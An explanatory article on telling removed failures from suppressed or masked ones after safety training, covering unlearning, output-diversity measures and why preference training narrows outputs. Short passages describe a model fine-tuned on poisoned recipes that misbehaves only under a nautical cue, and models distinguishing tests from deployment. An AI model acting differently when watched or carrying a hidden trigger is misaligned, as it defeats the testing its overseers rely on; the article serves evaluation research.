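# When safety training makes AI outputs more uniform: telling suppressed failures from removed ones

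## What it means to remove a failure and what it means to hide it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text from statistical patterns in enormous collections of writing. Some of what they generate is dangerous, false, private or biased, so developers train them further to stop it. This safety training often also makes a model's answers more alike. When a bad answer stops appearing, the training may have removed its source from the model, or it may only have made the answer rare. The answer may also still be common in situations that nobody has tested.

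*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examined methods for making a model forget chosen training texts, including news reports. One report said that bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel would be renumbered 669. After applying the forgetting methods, the researchers asked each model for the new number and had it choose the most likely next word at every step. The answers had nothing to do with buses. One model produced a disclaimer about external websites, and another produced a prayer. The models seemed to have forgotten the number, but when the researchers drew 64 random answers from each, all three treated models produced 669 at least once.

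Whether this shows that the models had kept the fact all along depends on how a model produces an answer and on what a model that had never read the report would have done.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The model computes the probability that each token comes next, given the text so far. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might get 8 per cent, "women" 6, "men" 5 and "students" 3, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities of every possible complete response to it.

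Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so one prompt gives one fixed answer. In Barolo's illustration, the next word would be "participants" every time, although the model gives it a probability of only 8 per cent. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so answers vary. Most chatbots sample, usually with a setting called temperature (T), which raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature below 1 makes the likelier tokens likelier still. The bus experiment produced 669 even at a temperature of 0.2, which makes a token that was twice as likely as its rival 2⁵, or 32, times as likely.

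Reisizadeh and colleagues also explain why greedy decoding misses such answers. The first revealing token may rank just below the most probable one, so greedy decoding never picks it. If random sampling does pick it, the tokens that complete the answer become highly probable.

Temperature changes the odds of each token, but as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, even the least likely token keeps a probability above zero. Developers can add a cut-off that discards unlikely tokens, but this changes the sampling and leaves the model unchanged. Even a model that was never trained on a fact has some chance of stating it. Removing a failure therefore cannot mean making the unwanted answer impossible.

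The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The result is a base model. Everything after that is post-training, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples and undergoes reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

Most safety interventions happen during post-training. Preference training makes a model more likely to give the responses that people prefer. Refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests. Unlearning tries to remove particular data, knowledge or abilities from a model. Adversarial defences train or equip a model to withstand prompts written to get around its safeguards.

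### Removal, suppression and masking

Removal means the model no longer has a capability or tendency, so it behaves like a model that never acquired it. Suppression means the model still has the capability or tendency but rarely shows it in ordinary outputs. Masking means the failure still occurs, or could occur, but the test being used no longer detects it.

These definitions involve three things that can change separately: what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a test can detect. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, call the first a capability and the second a propensity. Suppose a model can write a working computer virus and does so for one request in a thousand. It has the capability but a low propensity. A test of ten requests will almost certainly record no failures, which is also the result it would give for a model that could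 not write a virus.

Suppression and masking can also occur together. If the treated models in the bus experiment retained the new route number, the forgetting procedure suppressed it, and greedy decoding then masked what was left.

More sampling would have helped little in a case constructed by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional misalignment*. Earlier work had found that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can start to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. They then sampled 100 answers to each of a set of ordinary questions and found none that were misaligned. When they gave the questions a nautical theme, some answers were misaligned, including 8.7 per cent of those to a user bored on a fishing trip, compared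 with none for a user bored on a road trip. The misbehaviour depended on a cue that the ordinary questions lacked.

Masking can also arise because a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now distinguish test settings from real deployment more often than they did a year earlier, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.

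The line between removal and suppression is not perfectly sharp either. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an intermediate stage in which training has weakened the internal traces of some knowledge without erasing them, and the knowledge may still be partly recoverable. Evaluators may then need to measure how much knowledge is left and how hard it is to recover, not just whether it is gone.

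How much the distinction matters depends on who will have access to the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers may be satisfied if a phone number never reaches a user, but it has less reason to be if it publishes the parameters, because others can then train the model further and undo the suppression.

### The never-trained control

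To call something removed, an evaluator needs to know what its absence would look like. For knowledge, the usual control is a model trained in the same way but without the data to be forgotten.

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) states the idea in terms of the output distributions of the original model (p₀), the control (p\*) and the treated model (pᵤ). Unlearning should bring pᵤ as close as possible to p\*, by some chosen measure of distance. The probability of the forgotten answer should therefore be as low as it is in the control, which is not necessarily as low as possible.

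The strict version of removal concerns the whole training process. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines exact unlearning as a procedure that yields the same distribution of possible models as retraining without the forget set, the data whose influence should be removed. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Hardly anyone can meet this standard with a large model, so in practice researchers accept approximate similarity.

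The bus experiment included such a control, and it also produced 669 within its 64 draws. That may have been a guess, since 669 is a plausible successor to 666, or the control may have learned the number elsewhere. So the appearance of 669 does not prove that the treated models remembered the report. Showing that they did would require a difference between how often a treated model produces 669 and how often the control does, which cannot be measured from only the worst of 64 answers.

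In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) express reservations about calling retraining the "gold standard". Retraining is often prohibitively expensive, and someone has to decide which data to leave out. A developer who wants a model without Spiderman can drop every copyrighted image of him they find and still miss photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Dropping everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove much else too. Even then, a retrained model that has learned how phone numbers look may produce a particular number that was absent from its training data.

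These are good reasons not to treat the control as a guarantee of safe outputs. They are weaker objections to using it to measure what a particular body of data contributed, which is how tests of unlearning use it.

### Why tendencies have no equally clear standard

With deception or bias, the first problem is choosing the forget set. Bogen and colleagues observe that removal applies to discrete pieces of data and cannot target patterns that a model has learned across many of them. A bias against older job applicants may come from millions of sentences, most of them unobjectionable on their own, and no one knows which to leave out of the retraining. The model from before the safety training cannot replace the retrained one, because it may already have the bias.

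Nor is it clear what level of a tendency to aim for. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give this a mathematical form. In a standard model of capability, the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. More ability always helps. For propensities they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

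P ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only between the limits b₁ and b₂. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system chooses the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both earn less on average than they could. Training that pushed risk aversion as low as possible would therefore produce the reckless system. For deception, one might want a level of zero, but someone still has to decide whether bluffing in a card game counts as deception.

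Romero-Alvarado and colleagues add that many current tests measure a tendency as a single average, which depends on the mix of situations in the test, and don't separate the tendency from capability or refusal. For example, a model that declines every question about ethnic groups will give few biased answers, but its low score is weak evidence of how it would treat two job applicants from different groups.

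Planted failures are an exception, and much of the experimental evidence relies on them. Researchers know which data caused a tendency they planted, so they can properly test whether it has been removed by comparing the model with one trained without that data. GPT-4o trained without the poisonous recipes, for example, is a fair control for GPT-4o trained with them. But planted tendencies may be easier or harder to remove than ones that developed during ordinary training, and experiments on planted ones can't show which.

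### One word for several operations

Much of the confusion between removal and suppression comes from the word "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use it only for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with success judged against a model retrained without that set. They find that five other operations, which can overlap, are also called "unlearning".

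| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood suppression | Makes selected outputs less probable, for example by running training in reverse on the forget set |
| Representation obfuscation | Disturbs the model's internal activity on certain inputs, so that its answers become unsure or uninformative |
| Knowledge editing | Overwrites one association with another |
| Behavioural refusal | Trains the model to decline, or to reply that it does not know |
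| Inference-time intervention | Filters or steers inputs and outputs while the model's parameters stay as they are |

Specialists disagree about which methods remove a failure and which suppress it. Ren and colleagues sort methods by intention and put gradient ascent (training in reverse) and its variants under removal, though they report growing evidence that many such methods work more like suppression. Yoon and colleagues classify the same family, which includes the three methods in the bus experiment, as likelihood suppression. The designers' intention is therefore weak evidence of what a method did.

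Yoon and colleagues argue that many tests count a method as successful when the model fails to reproduce the reference answer, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. The never-trained control might score lower, because it would sometimes give a partly correct answer. A model can therefore score better by behaving less like the control. Their strongest example is a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and must later make the model unlearn them. If the model stops answering those particular problems but keeps the general skill it gained from them, the data still influences it.

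They consider several objections. One is that keeping the information from users is often enough, which they accept when the aim is only to control outputs. Another is that nobody can retrain the largest models for every deletion request. They reply that researchers should then name the best available substitute for the retrained control, or make a more modest claim. That seems right, whether or not researchers keep using the word "forgetting". A paper that reports forgetting without a control has shown that outputs changed, but not whether the information was removed or hidden.

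The operations in the table also affect the variety of a model's answers differently. Refusal training can replace many different answers with one stock sentence, while some forms of obfuscation spread probability thinly over many tokens. Retraining without the data would not be expected to produce either result. An evaluator can measure output diversity, the degree to which sampled responses differ in wording or meaning, without a control or access to the model's internals. If diversity falls sharply after safety training, does that show whether the failure has been removed, suppressed or masked?

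## Ways to measure how varied a model's outputs are

A fall in diversity is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of diversity fell. Answers can become more alike in meaning while their wording stays varied, or the other way round. Some measures use the model's token probabilities, while others need only sampled answers and compare either their words or their meanings.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides diversity into variety, balance and disparity, a division that originally unified work in ecology and economics. Variety is the number of different kinds of item, balance is how evenly the items fall into those kinds, and disparity is how much the kinds differ. Ten answers to a medical question might contain three recommendations, with eight answers giving the same one and the other two differing from it only in dose. That set has some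 variety but little balance or disparity. A single diversity score usually combines all three.

### Measures from token probabilities

Token entropy describes how undecided a model is about the next token. It takes the probability p of each candidate and gives

H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.14 nats. Since e^1.14 is about 3.1, this is the same uncertainty as a choice among about 3.1 equally likely tokens. If one token were certain, the entropy would be zero.

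An evaluator can measure the entropy of a whole answer by averaging it over the answer's tokens. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) does this along the greedy answer, so the average leaves out what the model might have written after a different first word. Token entropy also doesn't distinguish a choice between "big" and "large" from a choice between "yes" and "no".

The branching factor covers all the answers a model might give to a prompt. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, start from H(Y), the entropy of the distribution over complete answers. Its exponential is the effective number of answers. A tree that splits into B branches at each of N steps has Bᴺ endings, and setting this equal to the effective number of answers gives

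B = exp(H(Y)/N).

B is the exponential of the average entropy per token, and Yang and colleagues interpret it as the number of plausible next tokens at a typical step. A value of 1.2 means that most steps have only one likely next token.

Nobody can list every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues estimate B from 50 sampled answers per prompt. Small samples miss rare continuations, so the estimate rises as the sample grows from 4 to 64 answers. They therefore advise reading the absolute values as lower bounds. B also depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so they compare raw values only between models with the same vocabulary.

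An average also doesn't show where the choices occur. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one model chooses between two tokens at each of two steps, while another chooses among four tokens at the first step and has no choice at the second. Both have a branching factor of 2. Like token entropy, the branching factor counts two wordings of the same meaning as two different possibilities.

### Measures of wording

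The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. It is near 0 for constant repetition and 1 when no n-gram occurs twice. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) pools ten outputs for each prompt and calculates this ratio.

Long texts reuse common words, so distinct-n falls with length even if the ideas are just as varied. A corrected version divides the number of different n-grams, U, by the number that T random draws from a vocabulary of size V would be expected to produce:

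EAD = U / (V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᵀ)).

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, average this over runs of one to five tokens.

Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's answers are to one another. It is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the n-grams a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against all the others, so a high score means low diversity. A simpler alternative, which appears in *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025), is the Jaccard distance. For two answers with word sets A and B, it is 1 − |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|, the share of their combined vocabulary that appears in only one of them.

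All of these measure what *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) classes as diversity of form rather than content. Their scores rise when outputs use different synonyms for the same idea, but barely change when one output adds a "not" that reverses the meaning.

### Measures of meaning

Most measures of how much answers vary in meaning begin with embeddings. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that similar texts get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

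The mean pairwise distance between embeddings inherits the faults of the embedding model. As *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out, embeddings mix meaning with style, and there are millions of embedding models to choose from. The average also hides how the answers are grouped. For example, if ten answers form two unrelated groups of five, with identical answers inside each group, then 25 of the 45 pairs have a distance of 1 and 20 have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.56. Ten answers that all differ from one another by 0.56 get the same score.

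The Vendi score separates these cases. An evaluator puts the similarities of all K answers in a K × K table, divides by K and finds the table's eigenvalues λ, a set of numbers that sum to one. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ),

which runs from 1 for identical answers to K for wholly unrelated ones. When answers form unrelated groups of identical texts, the eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares. The two groups of five therefore score 2, while the ten answers that all differ by 0.56 score 6. People usually read the score as the effective number of distinct outputs.

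How distinct a Vendi score rates a set of outputs depends on how their similarity is measured. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) calculate one Vendi score from n-gram counts, which measures variety in wording, and another from embeddings. Karouzos and colleagues use the same embeddings for their Vendi score and their mean distance, so they warn that agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

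Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections in which they changed only one property at a time, either variety, balance or disparity. Several measures beat mean distance, the most widely used, on all three. Graph entropy, which treats the texts as a linked network, did best overall. Each collection held 10,000 items, so the ranking may not apply to a dozen answers to one prompt.

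A more direct approach is to sort the answers into clusters by meaning. The entropy is again −Σ p ln p, but p is now the share of answers in each cluster, and the sum is over clusters instead of tokens. Liu also reports the single-cluster rate, the share of questions whose sampled answers all land in one cluster. This rate is easy to understand but crude, since a question with nine matching answers and one exception counts as varied, just like a question with ten different answers.

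An inference classifier can judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues score each pair of answers as the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions. They then subtract the mean score over all pairs from 1, so the result is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications. Because the classifier was trained on single sentences, they compare answers sentence by sentence, in order, so two answers that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated. The score also can't distinguish a range of legitimate views from a model that contradicts itself.

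### Ten answers with one meaning

Suppose someone asks a model whether it is safe to mix bleach with vinegar. It is unsafe, because the mixture gives off chlorine gas. Ten sampled answers are "No, it is dangerous", "Mixing them is unsafe", "Definitely not", "That would be hazardous", "Never combine those two", "Keep them apart", "You should avoid this", "Absolutely not safe", "Please don't" and "It isn't safe".

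The ten outputs contain 33 words, 28 of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.85. No two-word sequence repeats, so distinct-2 is 1, the maximum. Yet a reader would put them all in one cluster, so the entropy across clusters is zero.

A second model answers "It is safe to mix them" five times and "It is unsafe to mix them" five times. The table compares the two sets of answers, treating each word as a token and the sampled frequencies as each model's true probabilities. The last three rows assume that the meaning of every answer is judged correctly.

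| Measure | Ten wordings, one meaning | Two similar sentences, opposite meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Branching factor | about 2 | about 1.1 |
| Clusters by word overlap (at least 0.4) | 10 | 1 |
| Clusters by meaning | 1 | 2 |
| Entropy over meaning clusters | 0 | 0.69 |
| Contradiction score | 0 | 1.11 |

The first model ranks as more varied than the second on the measures of wording and the branching factor, but as less varied on the measures of meaning. The second model is clearly less safe, since half its answers could injure someone. Lowering the overlap threshold does not fix the word-based clusters. The first model's answers still form eight clusters at a threshold of 0.2, and no threshold above zero merges all ten answers, because four of them share no word with any other.

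These measures also disagree on outputs from real models. When Karouzos and colleagues compared a base model with a post-trained version on story writing, the adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Methods that judge meaning directly are also imperfect. Liu ran an inference classifier on answers to questions whose answers all fell into one embedding cluster. The classifier labelled only 19 per cent of pairs as implying each other, compared with 9 per cent for questions whose answers fell into several clusters. When two answers give the same advice with different supporting details, neither strictly implies the other.

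None of these scores shows whether the lost variety was worth having. Where answers can be checked, Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculate embedding distance both for all outputs and for the correct ones alone. On one set of programming exercises, their base model scored 0.41 overall but 0.12 among correct programs, so much of its apparent diversity came from programs that were wrong in different ways. Diversity scores also don't distinguish stock refusals from repeated falsehoods, because ten identical copies of either get the same score.

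### One prompt or many

All the scores so far measure diversity within one prompt, using many answers to the same question. Karouzos and colleagues calculate each score per prompt and then average over prompts. To measure diversity across prompts, an evaluator collects one answer to each of many questions and scores how varied that set is.

A model's outputs can differ in how much they vary within a prompt and across prompts. A model that gives the same correct answer each time it is asked a given factual question has no diversity within a prompt but a great deal across prompts. A model that meets every request with one of ten stock refusals, picked at random, has some diversity within each prompt, but its answers vary no more when the questions change. An evaluator who sampled only within prompts could miss how little the second model's answers depend on the request.

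### Why the settings must match

Temperature and top-p affect every measure that uses samples. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. For four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, a top-p of 0.9 drops the last token and lowers the effective number of choices from 3.1 to 2.7. A temperature of 0.5 without top-p lowers it to 2.2.

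Sampling settings affect some measures more than others. Karouzos and colleagues sampled their base model at its recommended settings (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7) and at the settings they used for every model (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95). Switching from the recommended settings to the common ones lowered the adjusted n-gram score by 18 per cent, the embedding distance by 11 per cent and the contradiction score by 3 per cent. In Liu's tests on 50 factual questions, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 cut the single-cluster rate from 62 to 38 per cent.

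The number of samples matters because a small sample can miss rare answers. If a model gives a second meaning 10 per cent of the time, three samples have a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) of missing it, and ten samples have a 35 per cent chance. Liu's single-cluster rate accordingly fell from 46 per cent with three samples to 40 per cent with ten. The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of samples, so a score of 4 from five answers is not comparable to a score of 4 from fifty.

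Answer length can distort comparisons. When Liu raised the limit on answers from 40 tokens to 200, the single-cluster rate on 50 questions dropped from 32 to 8 per cent, partly because the character-overlap score used to form the clusters tends to be lower for longer texts. The branching factor usually declines as an answer goes on, even when the prompt is a string of random characters, so a model can look more concentrated just because it writes longer answers. Yang and colleagues therefore cut answers to the same length before comparing them.

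The measurement may be most sensitive to the clustering threshold. Another of Liu's tests put two answers in the same cluster if their embeddings were similar enough. The table gives the single-cluster rate for the same 50 questions and answers.

| Embedding model | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding | 94% | 78% | 14% |
| Nomic-embed-text | 98% | 92% | 52% |

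At a threshold of 0.85, the numbers of clusters that the two embedding models found for each question had a correlation of 0.03. Liu treats this as a sign that two independent methods reached the same overall conclusion. Most questions had a single cluster, which left little variation to correlate, but the result gives no reason to trust the cluster count for any particular question. The share of questions with a single cluster is more useful for comparing two models under the same clustering rule than for describing either model on its own.

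Comparisons before and after safety training need the same prompts, temperature, top-p, number of samples, length limit and clustering rule. Published figures rarely come from matching settings. For example, Karouzos and colleagues draw 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6, while Yang and colleagues draw 50 at 1.0. Some settings cannot be matched, such as the chat template (the standard text that surrounds a user's message), which a base model normally lacks.

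Matched settings isolate what the training changed, but users may get different settings. If a developer also lowers the temperature at release, users will see less variety than in the matched comparison. An evaluator who wants to know how often a failure reaches users should also test at the release settings.

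## Why training on human preferences narrows outputs

In preference training, raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. They usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where R is the reward and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the model of capability above. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, raters choose the higher-scoring one 52.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance.

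According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human preferences made outputs less diverse, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Later work has looked for the causes, several of which would narrow a model's outputs even if it had never produced anything harmful.

### The optimum of the training objective

A model that simply maximised the reward could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is the model as it was just before this training. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training maximises

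J = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what the model would look like if training solved this problem perfectly. Combining the two sums gives

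J = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The expression in the inner brackets is not yet a probability distribution, because its values over all responses add up to some total Z instead of one. Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution,

G(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes J = β ln Z − β KL(π‖G). Training cannot change Z, so the best it can do is bring the divergence to zero, which happens only when π equals G. At the optimum, the new probability of a response is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one.

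An exponential is never zero. If rewards are finite, every response that had some probability before the training still has some afterwards, however little the raters liked it. What the training changes is the odds between responses:

G(y₁)/G(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

Because β divides the reward gap inside the exponential, a small β turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with β = 0.001, a common setting. If two responses start out equally likely and one has 0.1 more reward, it ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, although raters could barely tell them apart.

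### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, of which A and B are harmless and H is harmful. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 1.0, 0.9 and 0. With β = 0.1, the multipliers are e¹⁰ (about 22,026) for A, e⁹ (about 8,103) for B and 1 for H. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 11,013, 2,431 and 0.2, and dividing each by their total gives the new probabilities. The table also shows the results for a stronger and a weaker penalty, and for a hypothetical case where H is deleted and nothing else changes. The last column is the exponential of the entropy.

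| | A | B | H | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| H deleted | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.087 | 2.4 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.000015 | 1.6 |
| Optimum, β = 0.01 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.0 |

At β = 0.1, the model still produces H about once in 67,000 samples, so an ordinary test would almost certainly miss it. Diversity has fallen to 1.6, whereas deleting H would have reduced it only to 1.9. It fell further because training also favored A over B, a harmless response that raters liked almost as much.

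At β = 0.01, nobody would ever see H in answers to this prompt, so whether it was suppressed or removed makes no practical difference there. But other prompts have their own starting probabilities and rewards, and the reward model may fail to penalise H in some of them. In theory, multiplying each probability at the optimum by exp(−R/β) and rescaling also restores the starting distribution exactly. This describes only the output probabilities, not how the network's parameters produce them.

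A strong penalty has the opposite weakness. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a choice between an answer with a reward of 0.75 and a better one with a reward of 1.0, where the worse answer started out 6.7 times as likely. The better answer became more probable only when β was below about 0.13. A bad response that is likely enough before training can therefore remain the most common one after training against it.

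The probability of the harmful response also depends on details that barely affect diversity. Some developers measure the penalty in the other direction, as KL(π₀‖π), and GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, may do so by accident. The optimum is then βπ₀(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1 in the example, A gets 0.80, B 0.18 and H 0.019. The two harmless responses have almost the same shares as before, and the effective number of responses is 1.8, but H is more than a thousand times as common as it was.

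### When the good answers have equal rewards

In mathematics and programming, training often gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer a reward of 0. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so at the optimum their relative odds are unchanged for any value of β. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another before training, it still is afterward.

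Actual training can narrow outputs more than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either a 1 or a 2 at random, with the same reward for both, using several values of β and several random starting points. In all but one of the runs with the standard objective, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. Any run that settled on 2 had not found the optimum, because 1 is still the more likely number there.

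Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the path that training takes. They analyse an idealised case with no KL penalty, in which the model chooses directly among outcomes. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Then

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

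Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.5. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. Multiplying each probability by its advantage gives 0.15 and 0.10, so the more likely answer gains more probability even though it is no better. Its higher probability then makes its next update even larger.

The equation predicts the resulting collapse only in the long run, although Sinha and colleagues call it inevitable. As the wrong answers disappear, the advantages of the correct ones shrink towards zero, so the drift slows. If all outcomes had the same reward, there would be no drift. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards their starting values. The effect can still be strong. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a model trained with GRPO put most of its probability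 on one region, despite a bonus for keeping entropy high. When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often its outcome occurred, the trained model covered all four.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy raises the rewards of good but unlikely responses just enough to offset the higher starting probability of the most likely good one. In the three-response example, with 0.9 as the threshold for "good", it raises B's reward from 0.9 to about 1.05. A and B then each have a probability of 0.5, and H's probability falls to 0.000009. The outputs are more varied than under the standard objective (2.0 effective responses instead of 1.6), and the harmful one is rarer. In the two-number task, many runs with this remedy produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

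Its benefits were less clear on open-ended chat questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from about 3.9 with standard training to between 4.1 and 4.6, depending on the direction of the penalty, but variety measured by embeddings did not improve. Even so, the example shows that an objective can make harmful answers rare without making harmless ones uniform.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

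So far the rewards have been given. They may themselves favour common answers, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They use a base model's probability for a response as a stand-in for its familiarity and write the reward, leaving out noise, as

R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln π₀(y),

where R_true is the real quality of the response and α the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

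π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(R_true(y)/β).

Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely responses. Among equally good responses, this works like a low temperature applied to whole responses instead of single tokens, with an exponent of 2 equivalent to a temperature of 0.5. For example, if A and B were equally good and started at odds of 5 to 3, an α equal to β would change the odds to 25 to 9. An α three times β would change them to 625 to 81, and B would make up only 11 per cent of the harmless answers.

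Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using GLM 4.5.

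This is good evidence that raters reward predictable text, but weaker evidence that they do so regardless of quality. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear writing may well be both more helpful and more probable. The direction of the effect is also better established than its size, because the estimates can't be used directly in the exponent. Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the average log-probability per token and on HelpSteer's own rating scale, whereas the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response and the reward scale used in training.

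### Which training stage narrowed the outputs

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much diversity real models lose and when, which formulas for an optimum do not show. They studied Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released the intermediate versions as well as the finished ones. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, arithmetic, stories and contested questions of value.

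The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model. The Think line learned to reason at length before answering. It first imitated about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The last stage was reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The Instruct line went through the same three stages but learned to answer directly, and its examples came from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero line went through only the reinforcement learning stage. The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's score.

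| Line | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In both lines that had all three stages, imitation reduced diversity more than preference training did. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line lost so much because its two teachers wrote alike, and a model that learns to match a narrow set of examples becomes narrow itself. DPO then had little diversity left to remove in that line, but it removed 23 points in the Instruct line, which still had some.

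The comparison between the lines does not isolate the effect of the training data, though. The Instruct line's imitation training started from the Think line's imitation-trained model, which had already narrowed, and recovered a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity, so the Instruct line's 38-point loss is a net figure. Some of its preference pairs also came from a GPT model's judgements, so the psychology of human raters is at most an indirect cause.

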